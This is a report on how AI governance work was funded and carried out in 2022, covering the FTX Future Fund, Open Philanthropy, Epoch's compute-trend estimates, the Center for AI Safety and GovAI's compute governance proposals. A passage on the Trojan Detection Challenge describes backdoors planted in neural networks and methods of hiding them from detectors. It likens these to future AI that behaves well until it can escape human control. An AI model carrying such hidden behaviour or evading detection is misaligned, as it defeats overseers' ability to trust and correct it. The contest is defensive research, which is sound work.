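# AI governance organizations in 2022: the FTX Future Fund, compute governance and the FTX collapse

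## How AI governance groups were funded in 2022, and what the FTX Future Fund added

AI governance is the study and making of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In 2022 a small group of nonprofits worked on it, focusing on the most powerful future systems. They included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, and Epoch, a new institute that tracked trends in machine learning. Their work ranged from strategic questions, such as which risks from advanced AI deserve priority, to proposals for particular governments and companies. Nearly all of it took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A large new funder, the FTX Future Fund, had also started and ended by then. It depended on the fortune behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

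Most of the donors in this account were longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future, partly by reducing extinction risks, is a key moral priority. Longtermist funders and headcounts mostly left out the many people in universities, companies and civil society who worked on bias, privacy or the effects of AI on jobs, which limits what the figures below cover.

### The field and its main funders

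About 100 people worked full time on AI governance in this narrower sense. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated the number at each organization that September and reached a total of 86 "non-technical" researchers, a category that covers governance, policy and work on the field itself. GovAI had about 10 of them and Epoch about 4. A commenter argued that the total should be closer to 55 because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and several other institutes employed few people who focused on AI safety. McAleese lowered some of the entries in response but left Georgetown's at 10.

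Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, made a wider count for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and estimated 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About a quarter worked on strategy, governance and advocacy, and the rest on technical safety. Hilton excluded people still training for this work and people whose work related to the risk only indirectly. The governance and strategy estimate, about 107, is the geometric mean of three others (151, 100 and 81). One of the three was adapted from McAleese's, so the agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks. The pool of people with some expertise was larger. In October and November 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people thought to know the longtermist side of the subject, and 107 answered.

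Open Philanthropy paid for much of this work. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It had supported the field for several years by 2022. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists GovAI, the Georgetown center and the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, among earlier grantees. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. Most of its money went to global health and wellbeing. The grants that most clearly concern AI governance come to about $16 million, or 2.5% of the year's total.

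| Recipient and purpose | Award month, 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, AI policy and governance | July | $5,149,398 |
| Technology Policy Fellowship, AI or biosecurity policy | January | $2,869,940 |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance research | March | $2,728,319 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy training | January | $2,023,322 |
| Epoch, general support | June | $1,960,000 |
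| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI governance research | March | $597,717 |
| Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, reports on AI talent and the microchip supply chain | March | $444,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI standards | April | $210,000 |
| GovAI, workshop on compute strategy | September | $50,532 |

"Compute" in the last row is shorthand for computing power. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

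The $16 million is the total awarded, and the money was paid out over several years. *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, on the site of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the largest grant as a three-year award, with an amount updated in April 2024; an earlier copy of the grants database gives $4,816,710. Some rows also cover more than AI policy work. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives one figure for fellows in AI and biosecurity combined. The awards to Epoch and the German think tank, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* and *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*, paid more for research that informs policy than for policy work itself. Whether to count a $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and impacts is a matter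 of judgment; including it would nearly double the total. Technical work received larger sums. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has a single April 2022 entry of $16.6 million for alignment projects, meaning research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, which is slightly more than the total for the whole table.

Two smaller sources supplemented Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which usually held two funding rounds a year. The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small grants, many to individuals. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants across all its causes, or about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). In a typical policy grant, the fund gave $15,000 in April 2022 to Caleb Withers, a former policy adviser to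 the New Zealand government who later worked on compute governance at the Center for a New American Security (*Exploratory research on machine learning, China’s attitude towards AI, and cybersecurity*).

The Long-Term Future Fund was only partly an alternative source of funding to Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. The fund was not a separate legal entity. Its fiscal sponsors were two linked charitable foundations, Effective Ventures in the United Kingdom and its American counterpart, which held its money and handled its legal and administrative duties.

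### The Future Fund's launch and its three channels

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as the longtermist grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Open Philanthropy went on to recommend well under $1 billion across all its causes in 2022. The safe development of AI was one of the fund's many areas of interest, alongside pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence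 and reasoning to do the most good.

The founders described 2022 as a year for testing ways to give money away quickly and at scale. Their main experiment was regranting, in which a funder gives outside individuals budgets and normally approves the grants they recommend. A pilot with 20 people began in late February. By early April the fund had signed up more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and it set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff screened each proposal for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, based partly on whether it later chose to fund the projects they had seeded. Another group, called "grant recommenders", had no budget but could submit recommendations through a streamlined form, and staff gave them some deference.

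The open call worked more like an ordinary grant competition. Anyone could apply during three weeks in March, and over 1,700 applications arrived. Reviewers gave each one an initial score out of ten. A fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those, which made up about 60 of the 69 applications it eventually funded. The remaining channel was staff-led grants, which went to projects that the team itself found and liked.

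Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, published the results of the first four months.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | AI portion | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million | Usually within 72 hours |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million | About two weeks for a large majority |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million | No figure published |
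| All channels | 262 | $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million | |

The rounded amounts do not add up exactly, and the update elsewhere gives $26 million for the open call. The total includes investments in companies, such as $10 million for the vaccine developer HelixNano. It also counts funding decisions rather than payments, and some recipients were still waiting for money when FTX failed in November.

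About 12% of applications to the open call took longer, mostly those that were complex, late, large or in unfamiliar fields. The open call was still unusually fast. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, also a lean operation, had a median response time of 29 days.

### How much reached AI governance

AI accounted for 29% of the Future Fund's grants by number but 15% by value, because regrantors put about 35% of their dollars into AI, while the staff, who controlled more than half of all the money, put in about 7%. The largest staff-led grants were outside AI, with $15 million going to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own, and $13.94 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for conferences, student groups and online resources. Effective altruism received $34 million in all, well ahead of AI. Of the regrantors' $11 million for AI, $5 million went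 to Ought, a nonprofit lab building a research assistant on top of language models, and the other 59 recipients got an average of roughly $100,000 each.

Beckstead and colleagues did not break down the $20 million between governance and technical safety. The only way to estimate the split is to read the grant descriptions in the fund's public list. In late July 2022, that list had only one entry solely about AI governance, a $35,000 grant for a policy retreat.

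A looser count would include organizations that did some AI policy work among other things. The Legal Priorities Project, a longtermist legal research group, received two grants, of $700,000 and $480,000. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance received $820,000 for work with the United Nations on existential risks generally. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for a researcher and an assistant to spend three years on AI policy and high-skill immigration. Rethink Priorities received $700,000 for research on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI. These five grants total $3.7 million. The sum rises to about $4.1 million with a $380,000 grant to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström for research on existential risk and AI, which also included policy work.

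So the identifiable total is between $35,000 and about $4 million, but the true figure could be outside that range because the July list was incomplete. It had 112 entries worth about $91 million, compared with 262 grants worth $132 million in the June update. None of its entries matches the single staff-led AI grant of about $5 million. A commenter under the launch announcement also noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible at the end of August, had later disappeared from the page. Neither GovAI nor Epoch appears on the July list, but they may still have received grants, since more than half of the fund's grants are missing from it.

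According to public records, Open Philanthropy gave much more to AI governance in 2022 than the Future Fund did, with about $16 million in grants that were fairly clearly for that purpose. The Future Fund made grants quickly, gave a series of small ones to people early in their careers, and offered the prospect of far more money to come.

### The fund's view of its experiment, and its critics

By June the team preferred regranting to its other methods. Beckstead and colleagues judged that they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants and that the program took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. They estimated that about 80% of the regranted money had gone to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor.

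The 80% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it is weighted by dollars. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million, while 110 grants of under $50,000 totaled about $2 million. The staff could have disagreed with nearly all the small grants and still arrived at 80%, yet the regrantors' local knowledge was supposed to matter most for those grants. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

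The open call went somewhat worse than the team had expected. It had hoped to attract founders from outside its own circles, but most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or from people already working in its areas of interest. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, when the team wanted projects that would start small and grow. Reviewing took about twice as long as planned. One reader of the update objected that three weeks was very little time for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to devise a fundable project, so the weak response was little evidence of whether such founders existed. Another, Parker Whitfill, asked how the fund meant to measure results. The fund had partly randomized who took part in regranting, which would have allowed a proper comparison of grantmakers a few years later. In June 2022 the evidence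 was almost entirely the team's own impressions of projects that had barely started.

The sharpest disagreement was over the fund's decision not to publish the names of its regrantors. When a reader asked for a list sorted by subject, other forum users defended the policy. Jeff Kaufman expected that named regrantors would be overwhelmed with requests, defeating the program's purpose of letting people act on what they already knew. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game and expose it to individuals who might fund harmful projects on their own initiative. A user called Gavin added that any new acquaintance of a named regrantor might be after money. One early critic, who had wanted a compromise with some publicity, came to think anonymity was reasonable.

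Gavin also said that secrecy risked nepotism, too little accountability, and a premium on socializing in the right places. He thought these were the smaller dangers, but pointed out that the open call had previously offset them by giving strangers a way in. Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund suggested that people without connections apply there instead. The Future Fund had stopped taking applications on 21 March and had no plans to resume, so for the time being a newcomer with an idea in AI governance could get its money only if its staff or a regrantor whose name was not public noticed them.

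## Two new organizations: Epoch and the Center for AI Safety

Epoch and the Center for AI Safety both began in 2022, and Open Philanthropy soon gave each millions of dollars. Epoch collected data on how fast AI was advancing so that grantmakers, policymakers and researchers could plan for it. The Center for AI Safety tried to get more machine learning researchers to work on safety. Neither focused on drafting policy that year, though people soon used Epoch's figures in policy arguments.

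### Epoch

Epoch, later renamed Epoch AI, dates its founding to April 2022. *Announcing Epoch*, which it published that June, names seven founders: Jaime Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu (associate director), Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to gather data on past trends in machine learning and use it to build quantitative forecasts.

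In the summary of its first year, Epoch mentioned only one source of funding, a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities, another Open Philanthropy grantee, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor and helped run its operations. Epoch planned to hire two to four full-time people that summer, at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. By early 2023 it had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time workers, and was asking donors for $6.07 million to cover two years from October 2023.

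Epoch had close ties to its funder, Open Philanthropy, which had already paid for Sevilla's research. Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, advised the new organization. Two of Epoch's first publications were guides by Ho to forecasting models developed at Open Philanthropy. One of these models, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power for transformative AI, based partly on comparisons with the human brain. Epoch was therefore well placed to answer questions that mattered to Open Philanthropy, but it also depended on Open Philanthropy for its budget.

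### How the founders measured training compute

Epoch became known for a study published shortly before it was founded. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. The paper came out in February, when its six authors were still at GovAI and five universities. All six went on to found Epoch with Roldán, a software developer, and the June announcement put the paper first among the group's work so far.

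Where a paper did not state its training compute, the team used one of two methods from an earlier OpenAI analysis. The first multiplies the number of operations a network needs to process one training example by roughly three, to cover the step that adjusts the network, and then by the number of examples processed. For a language model, this comes to about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice.

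The team tried both methods on a few systems, and the estimates differed by up to a factor of about two. The estimates cover only the final training run. Developers often train a model several times to find good settings, but papers seldom report these extra runs, so developing a system takes more compute than the estimates show.

To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed another sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable setting. Citations take years to build up, so for systems from 2020 onward the team relied on its own judgment. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the sample leans toward large, well-known models from academic papers and has less on commercial systems whose makers published little.

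The team then plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date and fitted straight lines. A straight line on such a chart means steady exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. To estimate margins of error, they refitted each line on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

| Era | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
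|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

The evidence for a speed-up around 2010 is strong. Growth before then roughly matched Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It became much faster once researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The result barely changes if the deep learning era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. Many accounts use the later date because of AlexNet, an image classifier from that year.

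The separate large-scale era is more doubtful. It begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and includes only systems that used far more compute than others of their time. The team first picked these systems by eye and then looked for a statistical cutoff that reproduced the choice. Looser cutoffs lengthen the doubling time from about 10 months to nearly 12. One plausible reason for the split is that large companies had begun to spend much more on single projects. One outside estimate put AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, at $35 million. But Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction, and the slower growth among the largest systems could be noise.

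Forecasts of compute depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every six months, but by a factor of 64 if it doubles every ten. Earlier studies had disagreed even more. OpenAI's analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to roughly OpenAI's period and treated all systems as one group, they got 3.7 months. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of years, and a short run of data from this field is a poor guide to the next few years.

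### Where the growth came from

GovAI reported in an August 2022 summary that training compute had doubled every six months and had grown 55 million times in 12 years. The two figures do not quite match, because doubling every six months for 12 years gives growth of about 17 million times (2²⁴). Growth of 55 million times takes 25.7 doublings, or one every 5.6 months, which is the figure Sevilla and colleagues found for all their systems since 2010. Rounding 5.6 months to six is reasonable, but over 12 years it changes the total growth by a factor of about three.

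The 55-million-fold estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 5.6-month doubling time runs from 5.0 to 6.2 months. Compute would have grown about 470 million times at a doubling time of 5.0 months and about 10 million times at 6.2 months. The estimate also describes the trend across notable systems, not the yearly growth of the single largest model.

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computing speed a dollar buys in graphics processors, the chips most used for training, doubles about every 2.5 years. That is 4.8 doublings in twelve years, so a given budget buys about 28 times as much computing speed. Dividing the 55-million-fold growth by 28 leaves a factor of roughly two million that better chips don't explain.

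Most of that factor must be higher spending, as developers bought or rented more chips and ran them for longer. Some of it came from chips designed for machine learning and from less precise arithmetic, which general price trends for graphics processors do not fully capture. A two-million-fold rise in spending is plausible because the starting point was tiny. The fitted line for 2010 starts at about 10¹⁵ operations, which one good graphics card of the time could do in about an hour. By 2020, an outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million. Spending cannot keep growing like this indefinitely because budgets are limited. The growth also left the largest training runs to organizations that could pay for them, which matters for the case for governing AI through compute.

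Epoch has kept to this kind of work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director counted hundreds of projects in three years and described its mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. In early 2026, Epoch AI still described itself as a nonprofit research institute that forecasts AI's development and its economic and social effects.

### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. They wanted to make "ML safety" an ordinary part of machine learning research. As Hendrycks taught it, the subject included making systems robust to unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring them for hidden behavior, aligning them with human aims, and "systemic safety", which includes using AI to improve people's judgment. The Center planned to train students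 through courses and attract established researchers with competitions and prize money.

The Center for AI Safety's first large project was a summer school for undergraduates. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) advertised nine weeks of remote study at 30 to 40 hours a week, with a $4,500 stipend on completion. Students took public university courses in machine learning and deep learning, and then studied Hendrycks's own material on safety. The Center was evidently still taking shape during this project. The announcement, from early May, credited the Future Fund's regranting program and did not mention the Center. Thomas Woodside, who managed the summer school, was supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for the first half of his work on it and employed by the Center for the second.

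According to Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, more than 450 people applied and the program admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many had thought the stated hours were exaggerated. The staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which Woodside blamed partly on tight deadlines and partly on the stipend. But most graduates said they would not have taken part without the money.

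Forty-four graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said the opposite. This is weak evidence of the program's effect, because the survey left out everyone who had quit. The program also reached few newcomers. Ninety percent of graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two thirds had read a book on the subject. Woodside planned a follow-up survey for the spring, when it would be easier to see whether anyone had changed career.

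That autumn the Center offered a shorter version of its summer program, an eight-week course for students who already knew deep learning (Center for AI Safety, *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*). The full program did not return in 2023.

### Competitions, prizes and the Future Fund's regrants

The clearest example of the Center's use of competitions is the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. A "trojan" is behavior that an attacker hides in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) describes this as the closest existing parallel to a future AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control.

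For its main task, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) trained 3,000 small image classifiers and hid trojans in half of them. Entrants used a third of the networks, which were labeled, to build a detector, then ran it on other networks. The score was the chance that a detector would rate a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing method scored 73.7%, and the winning team scored 99.98%.

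Other entrants tried to hide trojans better, and the organizers' detectors did no better than guessing against the best of them. In a final round, though, two teams perfectly detected trojans made with one of the top hiding methods. But defenders had hundreds of labeled examples of the attack they were looking for, which someone checking a downloaded model would rarely have. The contest also left out language models.

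It was one of three projects related to the Center's work that appear among the Future Fund (2022)'s published regrants. The Center's connection to them varies:

| Regrant | Amount | Link to the Center |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | The Center organized it |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Hendrycks helped organize it, mostly with university researchers |
| Robustness prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference | $30,000 | No clear link |

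The AROW workshop (2022) used the ECCV money to give three awards of $10,000 for papers on attacks that a person could see, such as artificial fog or snow, or attacks that a system's designers had not foreseen. The workshop's site credits the regranting program and lists two other researchers as contacts.

These amounts, too, are approvals rather than payments. Full stipends for the 63 graduates of the summer program would have cost $283,500, well below the $490,000 ceiling, though the program also had to pay teaching assistants and may have paid some dropouts for part of the course. The Trojan Detection Challenge now lists Open Philanthropy as its sponsor and does not mention the Future Fund. Its final rankings came out on 27 November, after FTX failed, so Open Philanthropy may have paid for the prizes instead. The three regrants total at most $570,000, far less than the $6.5 million that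 FTX companies transferred to the Center in 2022.

Open Philanthropy was also a major funder. Its *Center for AI Safety* (2022) reports a $5.16 million grant for general support in November, slightly more than its largest AI governance grant of the year and over two and a half times what it gave Epoch. A separate Open Philanthropy grant of $1,433,000 paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on robustness and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS. The conference also hosted a workshop on ML safety with $100,000 in prizes for papers. According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, half of this was for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Paying researchers to write about existential risk was a direct way to make the subject respectable, though it could also reward them for adding a few paragraphs to work they would have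 done anyway.

Almost all of this was technical research or training for it, and the Center belongs in an account of AI governance in 2022 mainly because of its later work. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and the Center became a public voice on AI policy. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy had described the Center as doing technical research and field-building. When it made its next general-support grant to the Center, of $4,025,729, it added "advocacy" to the description. The Center also continued its technical work, and in 2025 it and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions for testing AI models.

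## GovAI and the case for governing AI through computing power

Epoch's founders had measured how much computing power the largest AI systems were using. Researchers at GovAI argued that governments could use these systems' dependence on computing power to oversee AI. This approach, called compute governance, uses access to, or knowledge of, computing hardware to reach AI policy goals.

### GovAI leaves Oxford

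GovAI began in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University. It left in 2021 after its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university center depended on his appointment there. GovAI also expected independence to bring less administration and more freedom to hire and raise money. Dafoe became GovAI's president, and Ben Garfinkel, who had worked there for five years, became acting director.

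In his review of 2021, Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million for the coming years. He thanked Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and a donor who gave through the philanthropic adviser Effective Giving. GovAI first named this donor, then removed the name as the donor wished and described it only as a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry. The Centre for Effective Altruism became GovAI's fiscal sponsor. The charity behind the Centre took the name Effective Ventures in August 2022.

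In December 2021, Open Philanthropy made the largest known award up to 2022, $2,537,600 over two years. It later made grants of $50,532 for the compute workshop and $19,200 for a research assistant.

GovAI had far more money than it could spend at first. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) shows income of £5.61 million for GovAI's fund, spending of £0.70 million and a closing balance of £4.91 million. The income was worth about $7.5 million at that year's exchange rates, roughly twice what GovAI had raised in 2021. The accounts record a grant when the charity becomes entitled to it, so an award covering several years can appear in a single year. The accounts do not name GovAI's donors, and public sources leave much of the money unexplained. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a page edited by forum users, accounts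 for only about $3.8 million from three funders over GovAI's whole history to July 2022. FTX's bankruptcy soon exposed Effective Ventures, which held the balance, to possible legal claims.

Much of the money paid for three-month fellowships for newcomers to the field and for GovAI's first research scholars, who stayed for a year. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, the number of fellows rose from 12 in 2022 to 24 in 2023, when GovAI spent a total of $3.9 million.

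### The president's job at DeepMind

As soon as GovAI announced its plans, a reader objected to Dafoe's two roles. The reader pointed out that rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price, so anyone who worked at DeepMind and helped lead GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over research on regulation. GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, that people with clear conflicts would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. It added that its work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. Within about a year, GovAI was recommending policies to governments, so that last defense no longer held.

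GovAI later published a fuller conflict-of-interest policy. Garfinkel has the final say on most decisions. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions to themselves. GovAI does not accept donations from for-profit organizations. But Dafoe chaired the advisory board, whose recommendations GovAI had committed to following, and that board was due to become the board of trustees once GovAI was an independent charity. Recusal rules do little about the slower influence a founder can have on what an organization studies and whom it hires. The reader objected to that risk and did not allege that DeepMind had interfered in any research.

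### The Policy Team and its argument

In August 2022 GovAI announced a Policy Team to work out what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years. Markus Anderljung led the team of three, with Jonas Schuett specializing in corporate governance and Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch, in compute. They started with three topics. On corporate governance, they asked how a company's directors could oversee its managers and how to design an ethics board. On regulation, they asked whether the law should single out foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other developers adapt. On compute, they asked whether it was an especially useful point of control. The team called these topics "bets", planned to revise them, and expected to leave most of the advocacy to others.

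On 5 August, Heim and Anderljung answered a call for evidence from the UK government's Future of Compute Review, which was considering what computing facilities the country would need. They began their response, *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), by noting that AI models tend to perform better when developers train them with more compute. One of their examples was PaLM, a Google language model that took more than 64 days to train on thousands of chips. Renting equivalent cloud computing would have cost $9 million to $23 million.

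They then treated performance as a rough guide to a system's possible effects. A more capable system has more uses, including harmful ones, and its accidents can do more damage. Regulators cannot easily measure these effects before a system exists, but they can count the operations used to train it. Training data quality also affects performance, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Compute is therefore an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to improve performance, and better performance tends to increase risk. Compute also tracks performance much more closely among models of the same kind. Heim and Anderljung listed AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, next to PaLM as a model that had benefited from heavy compute use. AlphaFold used only a small fraction of PaLM's compute, but because the two are such different models, that difference is little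 help in judging which is more dangerous.

In 2022 Nvidia designed most of the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that wants to track or restrict chips can therefore concentrate on a few companies. It can't do this with algorithms, which anyone can copy.

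If compute is a fair guide to risk, a government has a reason to examine the largest projects more closely. The concentrated supply chain supports a more forceful policy, because it also gives the government the power to stop those projects. In their submission, Heim and Anderljung argued only for closer examination. They discussed the supply chain as a source of shortages, and advised the UK to work with the United States, the European Union, Taiwan and NATO to maintain the supply of chips.

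### What GovAI asked the UK to do

Heim and Anderljung's main proposal was tiered access. If the UK created a public fund of computing time for researchers, applicants for larger amounts would face more review. In June, they had sent a similar proposal to the planners of a US research cloud.

Suppose one university team wants to train a language model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Another team wants to build a model the size of GPT-3, which takes about 3 × 10²³, or roughly 2,600 times as much. Under tiered access, the fund could judge the small project only on its scientific merit and practicality. The large project's team would have to pass the same test and also explain how people might misuse the model, how it might fail, and what the team would do about it. Heim and Anderljung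 did not propose any cutoffs or say who would carry out the reviews.

The proposal covered only computing time that the government paid for. Heim and Anderljung themselves reported that private labs had built every AI system that set a new record for training compute since 2016, so tiered access to a public fund would not have affected any of those systems. They did expect regulation in general to become stricter over the coming decades as compute increased.

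They recommended "structured access" for dangerous models that already existed. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests and receiving answers. The developer can then watch for abuse and block some results. In their example, scientists had changed their drug-discovery software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated several with a higher predicted toxicity than known chemical weapons. An API could have withheld any molecule above a set toxicity, but nobody can impose such a limit on a model once its files are public.

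An API could also let outsiders study models they could not afford to run. BLOOM, a public language model released that summer, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and a suitable Nvidia machine had cost over $199,000 at launch. Heim and Anderljung suggested that the public fund should host important models for researchers to examine, including systems that government agencies used to detect tax fraud. They also asked whether the UK should provide computing time at all, since researchers might make better use of cash. The best argument for providing it was that a national buyer could negotiate lower prices.

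The submission ended by declaring that GovAI had no financial or other links to any company in the sector. This is hard to reconcile with Dafoe's position. The submission itself named Google as both a leading AI lab and a leading cloud provider, and Google and DeepMind had the same owner. Anderljung disclosed a part-time secondment to the UK Cabinet Office.

The review reported in March 2023. It recommended a national AI Research Resource, which several people who gave evidence had wanted, but paid little attention to risk. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin, Heim, Anderljung and OpenAI's Girish Sastry, called this a missed opportunity. According to the response, the review acknowledged in one short paragraph that heavy uses of compute "pose novel risks", but made no practical recommendations about them.

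The response from Whittlestone and colleagues went further than GovAI's submission and addressed the gap in it. They wanted tiered access, but also wanted AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold and possibly, later, to need a license for them. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In seven months, the proposals had moved from conditions on a public subsidy to duties for private companies. ChatGPT had come out during that time, and Whittlestone and colleagues cited the alarming behavior of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as a reason to act.

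### The US chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The government said it was concerned about China's military use of computing power, including for weapons design. The rules did not distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had taken part in the public debate beforehand. In 2020, Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn argued for keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, partly through controls on manufacturing equipment. In June 2022, CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a study of Chinese military purchasing records that identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. These publications don't show how much weight officials gave CSET's arguments.

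There is no comparable evidence for GovAI. In 2021, Khan wrote a GovAI report with Dafoe, Garfinkel, Anderljung and others on the tools the US government could use to shape AI. This shows the two groups worked together, but not that GovAI influenced a rule issued a year later. GovAI's published advice on export controls came after the rule. In 2023, for example, Heim and Janet Egan examined whether Chinese companies could get around it by renting the restricted chips through the cloud.

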